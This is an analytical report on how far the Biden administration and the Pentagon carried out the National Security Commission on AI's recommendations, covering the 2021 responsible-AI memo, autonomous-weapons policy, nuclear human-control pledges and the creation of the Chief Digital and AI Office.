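# How the Biden administration and the Defense Department responded to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

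## What the Commission asked the executive branch to do

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary body that advised the US government on how to prepare for military and economic competition in AI. Congress created it in 2018 through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019, the annual law that sets military policy. According to the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, its mandate was to advise the president and Congress on developing AI for national security and defense, including research investment, the federal workforce, and the ethics and risks of military use. Members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, the secretary of defense appointed two, and the secretary of commerce appointed one, HSToday reported. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense,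 was vice chair. The Commission began work in spring 2019, delivered its final report in March 2021, and closed on October 1 of that year.

Joe Biden had been president for about six weeks when the Commission published its final report, so the response fell almost entirely to his administration. The Defense Department, run day to day by Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, was responsible for responding to the military recommendations. To make their work easier, the Commission supplemented the report's 16 chapters with "Blueprints for Action", which list steps for named agencies, and supplied draft laws and executive orders.

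Congress was nevertheless the Commission's first audience. At a panel co-sponsored by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, Schmidt recalled asking a friend with a doctorate on commissions how such bodies fail (FDD, *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC*, 2023). The friend answered that most fail because people admire the report and then nothing happens. Schmidt and the staff therefore wrote bills intended for the yearly defense act. On March 12, 2021, Schmidt, Work and colleagues presented the recommendations to two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* (2021). The Commission then spent its last six months working with the White House, Congress and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), at that time the Defense Department's central AI office, to implement the recommendations. The commissioners still planned to concentrate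 on the next defense act during that period, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

The Commission's membership drew criticism because executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle sat on it while their companies competed for Pentagon contracts. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Wired that she saw "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" writing policy from the sidelines. Ylli Bajraktari, the Commission's executive director, replied in the same article, *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021), that most of the commissioners came from outside the tech industry. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected to the advice itself, which he thought leaned heavily toward deploying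 AI and offered no concrete rights to people whom it harms.

The Commission wanted the Defense Department to be "AI-ready" by 2025. The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* divides that goal into foundations and readiness itself. The foundations are shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that understands software, faster buying and budgeting, and the retirement of weapons ill-suited to warfare with AI. Readiness means new concepts for fighting, a common design for the networks that link the services, more research, and systems that work with those of allies. The Commission called the shortage of technical talent the greatest obstacle to both. It also wanted the department to spend $8 billion a year on AI research by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion, according to Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021). The summary gives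 no threshold for readiness, and the Commission asked Pentagon leaders to write the performance goals themselves, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the department met the 2025 target.

### What a president or deputy secretary can do without Congress

An executive order is a signed, published instruction from the president to federal agencies. It is binding if it rests on a power the president has under the Constitution or a statute. An order can create a White House council, as Bill Clinton did with the National Economic Council in 1993, or require agencies to appoint an official or write a plan by a deadline. A national security memorandum, the Biden administration's name for a presidential directive on security matters, serves a similar purpose, but the president need not publish it, and parts may be classified.

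The defense secretary, or the deputy secretary acting on delegated authority, can issue a memo or a directive. Memos are quick, and officials use them to assign tasks, set up committees or merge offices. A directive sets policy that stays in force until someone changes or cancels it. Congress has also granted rule-making powers in advance. *Title 10—Armed Forces*, as reproduced by govinfo, lets the president write regulations to carry out the duties it assigns, and a 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of sensitive technology. In diplomacy, a president can make a public pledge or join a non-binding declaration without the Senate's consent.

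Orders and memos cannot override a statute or appropriate money. On the Commission's advice, Congress had already required by law that the director of the JAIC report to the deputy secretary, so no memo could have moved the director under someone else. A president can ask for funds in the yearly budget request, and a department can move limited sums between accounts under rules that Congress sets, but new money takes an act of Congress. A later administration can also reverse an earlier one's orders by issuing its own.

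These limits divide the Commission's advice roughly in two. Raising non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 needed Congress, and so did new visa and green card rules. The following requests the executive branch could largely meet itself:

- Create a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the Vice President, to write a national technology strategy and oversee it.
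- Set up a Steering Committee on Emerging Technology, with three chairs drawn from the senior ranks of defense and intelligence.
- Appoint senior officials across the government to lead on responsible AI.
- Affirm in public that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.
- Coordinate export controls on advanced chipmaking equipment with allies.
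- Lead a coalition of allies on emerging technology, and reorganize the State Department for that diplomacy.

"Largely" matters, because a committee costs little and a State Department bureau needs staff and a budget.

### How to tell whether officials took the advice

An official action can match a recommendation without resulting from it. Some of the actions had begun before the Commission published its final report in March 2021. The Commission had been issuing recommendations since March 2020, and it noted in the report's preface that the executive branch had already incorporated some of them. On nuclear weapons, it asked the government to affirm existing policy, so the only new thing about a later statement could be that it was public.

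Congress ordered other actions. For example, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022), Section 226 of the defense act for fiscal 2022 gave the secretary of defense 180 days to set objectives for bringing AI into the department's work and required the military departments to create performance measures for those objectives. The Commission had also wanted performance goals. If the department then wrote some, it was obeying a law, and the Commission can claim at most to have persuaded lawmakers.

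The Commission's influence is hardest to judge when officials already agreed with it. Schmidt told the 2023 panel that a commission's former staff go into government and "they are your emissaries", and compared this to placing your own person in a company you hope to sell to. He had recently met one of them, Seth Center, at the State Department. Former staff surely do carry advice into government, as Schmidt said, but an administration may also hire them because it shares their views, and then it might have acted much the same without the Commission. The public record rarely separates the two explanations. It helps if a document cites the Commission, or if a policy matches its advice on a detail so unusual that nobody would have chosen it independently, such as a committee with three chairs.

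It therefore makes sense to judge whether an action matches the Commission's advice before considering whether the Commission deserves credit for it. This report uses three verdicts to describe the match, all as of January 2025, when the Biden administration ended.

A recommendation is *adopted* if the executive branch did much as the Commission proposed. The evidence must be an official act, such as an order, a memo, a published rule or a government statement, that matches the proposal on who is in charge, what powers they have and what those powers cover. A speech supporting the idea is not enough. If the act came before March 2021 or Congress required it, the recommendation still counts as adopted, but the Commission gets less credit.

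*Modified* means that officials pursued the same purpose in another form. This verdict also requires an official act, and an identifiable difference from what the Commission recommended, such as a body with a lower-ranking chair or a policy that covers fewer agencies. Almost anything the government does about AI serves some purpose that the Commission shared, so doubtful cases could easily be classed as modified. The act must therefore do the particular job that the Commission wanted its own version to do.

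*Not taken up* means not done by January 2025. Governments seldom officially refuse a recommendation, so this label usually rests on finding no action in the public record. That is weaker evidence than an official refusal, because a classified directive would not appear in the public record. The label also covers recommendations that officials were willing but unable to carry out. Defense Daily reported that Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who directed the JAIC when the final report appeared, said his organization had "a lot of work to do" before it could address some of the recommendations, because the foundations were missing.

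### What official record exists

Much of this judging is necessary because the Defense Department did not publish its own answer to the Commission, although Congress required it to write one. Section 247 of the defense act for fiscal 2022, which Biden signed on December 27, 2021, required the secretary of defense to report to the congressional defense committees every year for two years on the recommendations that concerned the department. Under the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, the secretary had to state whether the department intended to carry out each recommendation. If it did, the secretary had to provide a timeline and a plan, and specify any extra money or legal authority needed. If the secretary found the advice unwise or unworkable, or believed the department was already doing the same thing another way, the secretary had to justify that conclusion.

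The secretary also had to brief the committees at least once a year on progress and on the funding for each activity. An earlier House amendment, as posted by the House Rules Committee, would have required briefings twice a year and a list of the relevant programs and their funding in the president's budget for fiscal 2023 and 2024. Congress dropped the list, which outsiders would most likely have seen because budget documents are mostly public, and left the information to briefings that are not public.

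No Section 247 report appears to be public. The law on military reports requires the department to post whatever it must send to Congress, as far as practicable, except for classified or proprietary material, anything exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and anything else the secretary withholds for national security. Since December 2022 the department has also had to publish a list, twice a year, of the reports it has delivered, with the title, date and section of law for each. Those lists should show whether the two reports ever reached the committees. The lack of public copies is poor evidence that the department never wrote the reports. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the department tracked its reporting duties in separate systems and delivered most reports to Congress in hard copy.

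The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, another congressional commission from the same years, shows what a public record of implementation could look like. It made 82 recommendations on cyber defense in March 2020, and it and its successor project have published a running count of how many have been carried out. In August 2021, FCW's *New Solarium report highlights policy strides, funding stumbling blocks* (2021) put the share fully implemented at 22 percent. A year later it was 30.5 percent, according to Edwards (2022), in *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report*. By 2024 it had reached 48 percent, but FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) puts it at 35 percent, with another 34 percent nearing implementation and 17 percent on track. Nearly a quarter of the recommendations once counted as fully implemented had lost that status, amid cuts to staff and funding at the government's cyber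 agencies.

The Solarium figures have their own weaknesses. The commission's former staff grade the government on the commission's advice, and they count a recommendation as "on track" when officials are merely considering it. But they publish their definitions and are willing to withdraw a rating, and the AI Commission appears to have no comparable yearly count. The 2025 decline is also a good reason to judge what an administration did separately from how long those actions lasted.

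Several imprecise figures circulate about the AI Commission. The most striking is that its advice entered more than 190 laws in 2021. This claim goes back at least to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, which credits Wired and lists none of the laws. A blog's repost of the Wired article gives the figure as 19 and does not contain the number 190. The higher figure cannot be a correct count of laws, because too few were enacted that year. Congress numbers its laws in order, and the defense act of December 27, 2021 was only the 81st from the Congress that convened that January. Even with the several dozen bills from the previous Congress that became law in early January, the total falls well short of 190.

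The figure of 19 counts recommendations that all went into a single law, the defense act for fiscal 2021. It comes from the Commission's closing statement, which *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* (Leishman, 2021) summarized as "over 19". A stray zero may have turned that into "over 190", but this is a guess, and the newsletter item also gives the correct figure further down, which counts slightly against the guess. Schmidt estimated in 2023 that something like two-thirds of the Commission's draft legislation had become part of the defense acts. His estimate has a different base, since it leaves out every recommendation for which the staff wrote no bill.

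All of these numbers measure success in Congress, and the 19 recommendations became law before Biden took office. The numbers provide almost no evidence of what the executive branch chose to do. That evidence has to come from the orders and memos.

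## The 2021 responsible-AI memo and the rules for weapons

Hicks signed one of the earliest of those memos on May 26, 2021, twelve weeks after the Commission published its final report. Its subject was responsible AI, the Defense Department's name for building and using AI in line with five ethical principles. The department had adopted the principles in February 2020, under the previous administration. In the three-page text that the Department of Defense (2021) released, Hicks reaffirmed all five:

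- *Responsible*: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for what they build and deploy.
- *Equitable*: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- *Traceable*: the relevant staff understand how a system works and how engineers developed it, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- *Reliable*: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
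- *Governable*: engineers build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch off a deployed system that misbehaves.

The principles cover all the department's AI, from business software to autonomous weapons. They are also loose, and do not specify how much judgment is "appropriate". Hicks therefore devoted most of the memo to applying them, under six tenets. Governance means oversight within each part of the department. "Warfighter trust" covers training and a testing framework with real-time monitoring and user feedback. Under the two tenets on buying, officials should manage AI risks throughout a product's life, and the council of senior officers that approves military requirements should include responsible AI in them. The other two tenets call for cooperation with allies, universities and industry, and for a workforce with the right skills.

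Hicks put the JAIC in charge of coordination and told its director to work through a Responsible AI Working Council. The services, the Joint Staff, the general counsel, the inspector general, the privacy office and others each had to send a representative at the level of a colonel or a civilian equivalent. She ordered four tasks, with these deadlines:

| Task | Time allowed | Date due |
|---|---|---|
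| Name the council's members, whom the JAIC then trains | 14 days, then up to 30 more | June 9 and July 9, 2021 |
| Write a strategy and implementation plan, the "Pathway" | 90 days for a first version, 150 for the final one | August 24 and October 23, 2021 |
| Report on responsible AI in acquisition | 120 days | September 23, 2021 |
| Present a plan for finding and training skilled staff | Fixed date | October 1, 2021 |

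The Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) came out nearly eight months late. Its cover is dated June 2022, and a label inside the file indicates that Hicks signed it on June 15, 385 days after the memo instead of 150. The council may still have met its own deadline, because Hicks set dates for it to deliver a plan but none for her to approve or publish one. No dated draft from 2021 appears to be public, but any plan the council delivered that autumn differed from the text Hicks signed. Another label records a revision on June 3, 2022, and the signed plan gives duties to the chief officer of the CDAO, a post that did not exist in October 2021. The JAIC's absorption into that office probably explains part of the delay.

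The 47-page Pathway lists lines of effort, goals and estimated timelines under each tenet, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). Responsible-AI leads across the department had a year to send the chief officer their best examples, failure modes and ways of reducing risk. They owed another report within six months. Counting from Hicks's signature, the six-month deadline fell in mid-December 2022 and the one-year deadline in mid-June 2023.

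There is some evidence that officials carried out the plan. CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli* (2022) describes how Staheli came from MIT to lead the office's responsible-AI work shortly before the Pathway appeared. In November 2023 the CDAO published a Responsible AI Toolkit, which guides project teams through checks on their systems. The leads' reports would be better evidence, since a toolkit can exist without changing how anyone builds a weapon, but those reports do not appear to be public.

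### What the memo took from chapter 7

The Commission had addressed the same subject in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, chapter 7 of its final report. It argued that AI systems are often prone to failure near the limits of their abilities, and that agencies lacked common measures of a system's trustworthiness. It wanted the Defense Department to build a testing framework with continuous checks, share testing tools widely and update its test ranges. Hicks included a similar framework among her tenets, but none of her four tasks directly concerned testing, so this request counts as modified.

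The Commission asked for a full-time, senior responsible-AI lead in every agency critical to national security and in each branch of the armed services, and warned that part-time volunteers would not be enough. Hicks asked for council members but did not require them to work on responsible AI full time. The Pathway later came closer to the proposal by giving duties to responsible-AI leads across the department. Even so, the Defense Department adopted the proposal only in modified form. Hicks had no authority over other agencies, and the White House's later requirement for chief AI officers is a separate matter.

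The memo falls furthest short of the Commission's advice on accountability. The Commission wanted auditing and reporting requirements, a review process for the riskiest systems, a way for people to raise concerns about irresponsible development, and an appeals process for people harmed by AI systems. Hicks repeated the principle that methods should be auditable, and she gave the inspector general and the privacy office seats on the council. But she did not require audits or create a way to file complaints or seek redress. Autonomous weapons already had a high-level review under a separate directive, and a presidential memorandum of October 2024 set rules for high-risk uses of the department's other AI. The memo also omits the Commission's proposals for research on robustness and on how people work with AI, although Hicks could have pursued those elsewhere.

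The Commission probably caused little of this. The principles were already 15 months old, and Hicks told the JAIC to base the council's training on a pilot course it had already run. Chapter 7 itself acknowledged that the Defense Department was the only agency with a dedicated responsible-AI lead. Hicks did not cite the Commission. The timing and the move from one central office toward leads across the department are consistent with the Commission's influence, but officials already applying the principles could easily have made that move themselves.

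### The weapons directive and the five recommendations

The department's main rule on autonomous weapons is older than the Commission. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets on its own. The weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the military fields it. Changes to how the weapon operates require new tests.

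In Chapter 4 of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the NSCAI judged that existing procedures could ensure safe and lawful weapons, and it did not ask for a new directive. Hicks nevertheless approved a new version of the existing one, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023. Breaking Defense quoted a description of it at its release as "not a major policy change", and it prohibits no particular weapon. According to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, it also kept the duty to use these weapons with care and under the law of war. The new version added a requirement that AI in weapons be consistent with the ethical principles and the Pathway, which gave Hicks's 2021 memo an influence on weapons policy that it had lacked.

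The Commission's five recommendations in chapter 4 dealt mostly with other countries. The Commission also wanted the United States to state publicly that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to do so in the next Nuclear Posture Review, in which an administration sets out its nuclear policy. The October 2022 review commits the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The commitment appeared in the document the Commission had recommended, though that was also an obvious place for it.

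The Commission also wanted the government to seek the same promise from Russia and China. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged both to match the commitment that the United States, Britain and France had made. On November 16, 2024, Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was progress, because Chinese experts in earlier unofficial talks had hesitated to say their government would make such a commitment. Russia had made no equivalent pledge by January 2025. The recommendation counts as adopted because the Commission asked officials to seek commitments, and they did.

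The Commission admitted that nobody can verify these promises but thought they could still help. A country has less reason to automate nuclear launch if it believes its rival is not doing so, though an unverifiable promise gives a suspicious government little reason to believe that. The Commission also noted that some leaders might automate launch because they trust machines more than their own officers to carry out an order.

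Talks with Russia and China went less well. The Commission wanted to add AI to the existing US-Russian dialogue on strategic security and to create an equivalent with China, with military, diplomatic and security officials on both sides. It hoped these would lead to rules for autonomous systems, modeled on a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and to "tripwires" that stop a machine from escalating a conflict without human approval. Biden revived the dialogue with Russia in 2021, but his administration suspended it after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American and Chinese officials met once on AI, in Geneva on May 14, 2024, with Seth Center, a former Commission staff member, helping to lead the American side. They discussed the risks of AI in general and had held no second round by January 2025. The administration therefore carried out this recommendation only in a modified and much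 weaker form.

The Commission wanted the United States and its allies to agree on common standards for developing, testing and using AI-enabled and autonomous weapons, and it suggested building on Directive 3000.09 and the ethical principles. The State Department did much of this in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023 and revised that November. States that endorse the declaration commit to legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, rigorous testing, training, and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The February version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, which the November revision dropped. More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, though neither Russia nor China had. It is not legally binding,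 but the Commission had asked for standards of practice, not a treaty, so the recommendation counts as adopted.

The remaining two recommendations called for research. To make future arms control verifiable, the Commission proposed weapons that produce authenticated records of their operation, which inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation. To slow proliferation, it wanted features that stop unauthorized people from using or reprogramming a weapon. It suggested sharing these features with Russia and China, as the United States had shared locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, but conceded that AI might have no equivalent. The Political Declaration has no verification system. Directive 3000.09 requires designers to minimize the risk that unauthorized parties gain control of a weapon, but that rule dates from 2012 and concerns American systems. The Defense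 and Energy Departments may have funded relevant work in classified programs or at the national laboratories, so it is unclear whether the government acted on either recommendation.

### The dispute over a ban

Most of this advice assumes that countries will keep building autonomous weapons, because the Commission rejected a treaty against them. It argued that properly designed and tested weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorizes their use. It also expected some of these weapons to spare civilians. In a study it cited, about half of the incidents in which US forces killed or injured civilians in Afghanistan resulted from misidentified targets, and better recognition software might reduce such errors.

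The Commission thought that once someone had authorized an attack on a target or a group of targets, a weapon could complete the later steps itself, without a person approving each one. Human checks would be more frequent in a city, where conditions change more, than under the sea. Requiring approval at each step might push commanders toward unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

The Commission objected to the treaty itself partly because states had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. It also thought compliance would be impossible to verify, because inspectors would need to see a weapon's code, which no military is likely to show them. It expected that Russia and China would not keep their promises, so a ban would mainly restrain countries that obey international law. If some allies joined while the United States stayed out,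 American and allied forces would also find it harder to fight together.

The Next Web (2021) reported that critics immediately disputed these claims. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who spoke for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, feared that the report would spread weapons that decide whom to kill. Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* explains that many in the human rights and arms control community doubt that fully autonomous weapons can be trusted to comply with humanitarian law at all. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, faulted the Commission for not exploring the danger to civilians in more depth. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular target, so civilians may be harmed when the weapon behaves unpredictably, but the Commission had examined system failures and unforeseen interactions mainly as causes of escalation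 between states.

The Commission's answer rests on human authorization, legal review and testing, but its own chapter 7 makes testing hard to rely on. The Commission expressed confidence in existing procedures in chapter 4, yet wrote in chapter 7 that traditional testing is insufficient and that "an entirely new type" will be needed. The two chapters can be partly reconciled, since chapter 4 refers readers to chapter 7 for improvements. Strict reviewers can also refuse any weapon that fails its tests, though they cannot act on flaws that the tests miss.

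The Commission's argument about verification is also open to question, because it welcomed a nuclear pledge that nobody can verify. But the temptation to cheat is greater with autonomous weapons, which could win battles, while few governments see much advantage in letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. The problem of definition looks less serious. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, with limits on the rest. The Commission left room for regulating specific types once compliance is verifiable, so it and the Red Cross differ mostly on whether to wait until then. The Biden administration sided with the Commission and continued to oppose a binding treaty, as its predecessor had.

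### What survived in 2025 and 2026

The principles, the Pathway and the revised directive were all still in force when Biden left office. The largest change came on January 9, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department, also called the Department of War since 2025. The strategy gave "Responsible AI" a different meaning (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and rejected models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. Contracts for AI services had to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, by July 8. That language limits suppliers, but the department can still hold itself to stricter rules than the law requires, which was the purpose of the 2020 principles.

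Hegseth did not repeal the principles by name. He told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy, and the CDAO's *Responsible AI*, a web page still available in mid-2026, asks staff whether their systems align with the ethical principles and whether they use the toolkit. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treats responsible AI and ethics as "blockers" to eliminate. That is slightly inaccurate, because Hegseth's list of blockers includes data sharing, contracting, and testing and certification, while responsible AI has its own section. Listing testing as a blocker may matter more. Hegseth also created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, and he wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The reviews in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, not statute, so the board's power could on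 its face extend to them.

President Donald Trump kept more of the older vocabulary in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he issued on June 5. It replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum, but it requires AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. It also holds commanders accountable and orders standard testing methods within 120 days. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's commitments to civil liberties as lip service. Neither Hegseth's strategy nor the public text of Trump's memorandum mentions nuclear weapons, so neither withdraws the nuclear pledge.

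Trump also ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and to review it every year. CSIS, a Washington research institute, called this the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Yet the Commission wrote in 2021 that department rules already required a yearly review, and the department still took a decade to replace the 2012 directive. It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline. In July, a Just Security article described the update as pending and called for tighter definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* called for a broader definition that would cover the software that selects targets and commands drones as well as the drones themselves.

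Meanwhile, the department has been organizing to use more of these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*). Two months later, the command's planners received near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress may yet write some of the rules itself. A Senate panel had approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

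## The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the goal of readiness by 2025

The Commission gave the Defense Department more advice about organization and money than about ethics. Robert Work went through the main proposals at a Pentagon briefing on April 9, 2021, alongside Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the JAIC's director. According to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Work said that the United States had neither organized to win a technology competition with China nor written a strategy for one. He wanted the department to:

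- make the JAIC its "AI accelerator", the office that gets working applications into use on a large scale;
- set up the Steering Committee on Emerging Technology, with three chairs: the deputy secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the second-ranking official in the office that oversees the intelligence agencies;
- put an AI team in every combatant command, the 11 headquarters that run military operations in a region or of a particular kind;
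- set performance goals for AI readiness within the fiscal year;
- spend about $8 billion a year on AI research and development.

NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, the summary of chapter 3 of the final report, gives the end of 2021 as the deadline for the goals and for the design of a joint network that would carry AI applications across the services. It defines an AI-ready department as one whose service members have baseline digital literacy and the infrastructure and software needed for "ubiquitous AI integration" in training, exercises and operations.

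The accelerator was supposed to help others build AI. In a January 2021 draft of its report, NSCAI conceded that the JAIC could not identify every use for AI in the department. The Commission wanted a shared stock of data, trained models, software and computing that teams across the department could use. New programs would have to follow the common design, and existing ones would become compatible by 2025 wherever possible. At the briefing, Robert Work acknowledged that the JAIC was already building something similar, but the Commission wanted a broader system.

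The department had created the JAIC not quite three years earlier, in June 2018. Its AI strategy assigned the center to build a "common foundation" for the services and prevent duplicated work, MeriTalk reported. The center first reported to the Chief Information Officer, who runs the department's networks. Congress then moved it under the deputy secretary, on the Commission's advice, and let it make some of its own purchases on a trial basis. The JAIC therefore had much of the standing the Commission wanted for it before Kathleen Hicks decided anything about its future.

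### How Hicks built the office

Hicks decided to replace it, and on December 8, 2021, about two months after the Commission closed, she signed a memo creating the post of Chief Digital and AI Officer, with a supporting office, the CDAO. The office would start work on February 1, 2022 and reach full operation by June 1. The memo covered three existing bodies: the JAIC, the Defense Digital Service (a small team of software specialists from industry), and the Chief Data Officer's staff. The Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), a memo Hicks signed on February 1, added the group behind Advana, a data platform developed in the comptroller's office to support the department's financial audits.

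John Sherman, the Chief Information Officer, ran the new office at first. He justified the merger by saying that one organization could now handle everything from collecting data to advanced analytics, according to The Watch's *U.S. Defense Department moves closer to digital cohesion*. Groen had made a related point in April, when he said that all AI in the department depended on good networks, data services and security.

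Hicks chose the merger and the chief officer's rank, but the office inherited many of its powers:

| Feature of the CDAO | Origin |
|---|---|
| Merger of four bodies, and a chief officer among the secretary's principal staff | Hicks's decision |
| Direct line to the deputy secretary | Defense act for fiscal 2019, as amended, which already gave this line to the JAIC |
| Access to all the department's data | Defense act for fiscal 2020 |
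| Authority to make its own purchases | Defense act for fiscal 2021, under conditions that the department's purchasing chief set in August 2021 |
| Faster hiring of specialists | Existing statute and federal regulations |
| Right to request waivers of department policy, with a deadline for the reply | A directive written for the Defense Digital Service, which Hicks extended to the new office |

The defense act for fiscal 2020 requires the Chief Data Officer to report to the secretary and deputy secretary through the Chief Information Officer, and Hicks could not change that. She could transfer the data officer's staff to the CDAO and "operationally align" the data officer with it, meaning that the two would work together day to day. This left the staff in the CDAO while their former leader still reported through the Chief Information Officer, so Hicks told the CDAO to draft a bill that would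 end the split.

The arrangement probably caused little trouble in its first months, because Sherman held both jobs. It divided authority in practice once Craig Martell, who had led machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft, became chief officer in June 2022. By November 2024, the chief officer was also the department's Chief Data Officer, according to the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024). It is unclear whether Congress had passed the bill Hicks wanted or the department had found another way around the rule.

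### What other offices kept

The merger left many responsibilities outside the CDAO. Hicks divided the work in a second memo of February 1, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). The Chief Information Officer kept cloud computing, networks and cybersecurity. The under secretary for research and engineering kept the technology strategy and AI policy from basic research through early prototypes, and the CDAO took the lead only when a prototype was ready for trial in operations. Other under secretaries kept industry relations, budgets, training and personnel. The CDAO led policy on responsible AI but had to work with the research and testing offices on it.

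This division matters for the 2025 goal because the chief officer did not fully control the infrastructure, workforce or budgeting that the Commission counted among the foundations of readiness. The officer could help set infrastructure requirements, and the memo made the officer an "advocate" for the workforce until the department settled on a larger role. Leaving early research to other offices did fit the Commission's advice, since Work had proposed a dedicated AI fund under the research chief to help small companies get from a prototype to a contract.

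Hicks expected a permanent charter settling these roles to be drafted by June 1, 2022, but it did not take effect until November 18, 2024, two months before the administration ended. The charter strengthened the office by authorizing the chief officer to issue department-wide policy, chair a council to settle disputes about data and AI, and coordinate the development of the AI workforce.

On waivers, however, the charter was weaker than the memos it replaced. The Defense Digital Service's directive had established a right to request a waiver and get an answer by a deadline. Hicks canceled that directive in the charter and did not restore the right. The charter provides only for removing barriers in coordination with other senior officials, who have no deadline to agree. The monthly board that Pete Hegseth created in January 2026 can waive requirements, a far more aggressive approach to the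 same problem.

The CDAO took over the accelerator's job, and the charter makes the chief officer responsible for "accelerating the adoption" of data, analytics and AI. The Commission had asked Hicks to build up the JAIC, but she dissolved it into a larger organization with wider duties, including making sure that Advana could pass an audit. The recommendation therefore counts as modified. There is a good argument for her version, because AI projects often fail for lack of usable data. But the reorganization took up part of the short time before 2025, and it left the office responsible for a good deal of administrative software that the Commission had not had in mind. Neither of the founding memos mentions the Commission.

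### The committee, the command teams and the network

The Commission wanted the steering committee because it thought only the department's top leaders could get the services and intelligence agencies to work toward the same goals. The three chairs were to identify funding gaps, remove bureaucratic obstacles and oversee a technology annex to the national defense strategy. Work complained that the department's previous list of priority technologies had ten entries, which he thought meant the department had no priorities. In February 2022 Heidi Shyu, the department's research chief, published a new list of 14 technologies.

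Congress had acted on an earlier version of the idea. Marine Corps Times noted that the defense act for fiscal 2021 provided for a similar group, but the law only allowed the secretary to create it. Hicks worked instead through a Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which she chaired with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and which oversaw Replicator, her 2023 program to field thousands of cheap drones. That group had some of the proposed committee's tasks and two of the Commission's three chairs. It lacked the chair from intelligence, and joining defense with intelligence was the main reason to have three. No committee with all three appears in the public record, so this recommendation counts as not adopted.

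The proposal for AI teams at the combatant commands fared better. AFCEA's *Specialized Teams Could Lift Combatant Commands' Use of AI* describes the Commission's plan for teams of data scientists, software engineers, testers and product managers who could manage an application from first idea to retirement. They would adapt tools from other commands or the JAIC and write new ones where none suited. Smaller groups would work alongside operational units and look for quick improvements. The commands were already interested. Northern Command had just tested three AI decision aids in an exercise simulating a global crisis with two major adversaries, and its commander was asking for more.

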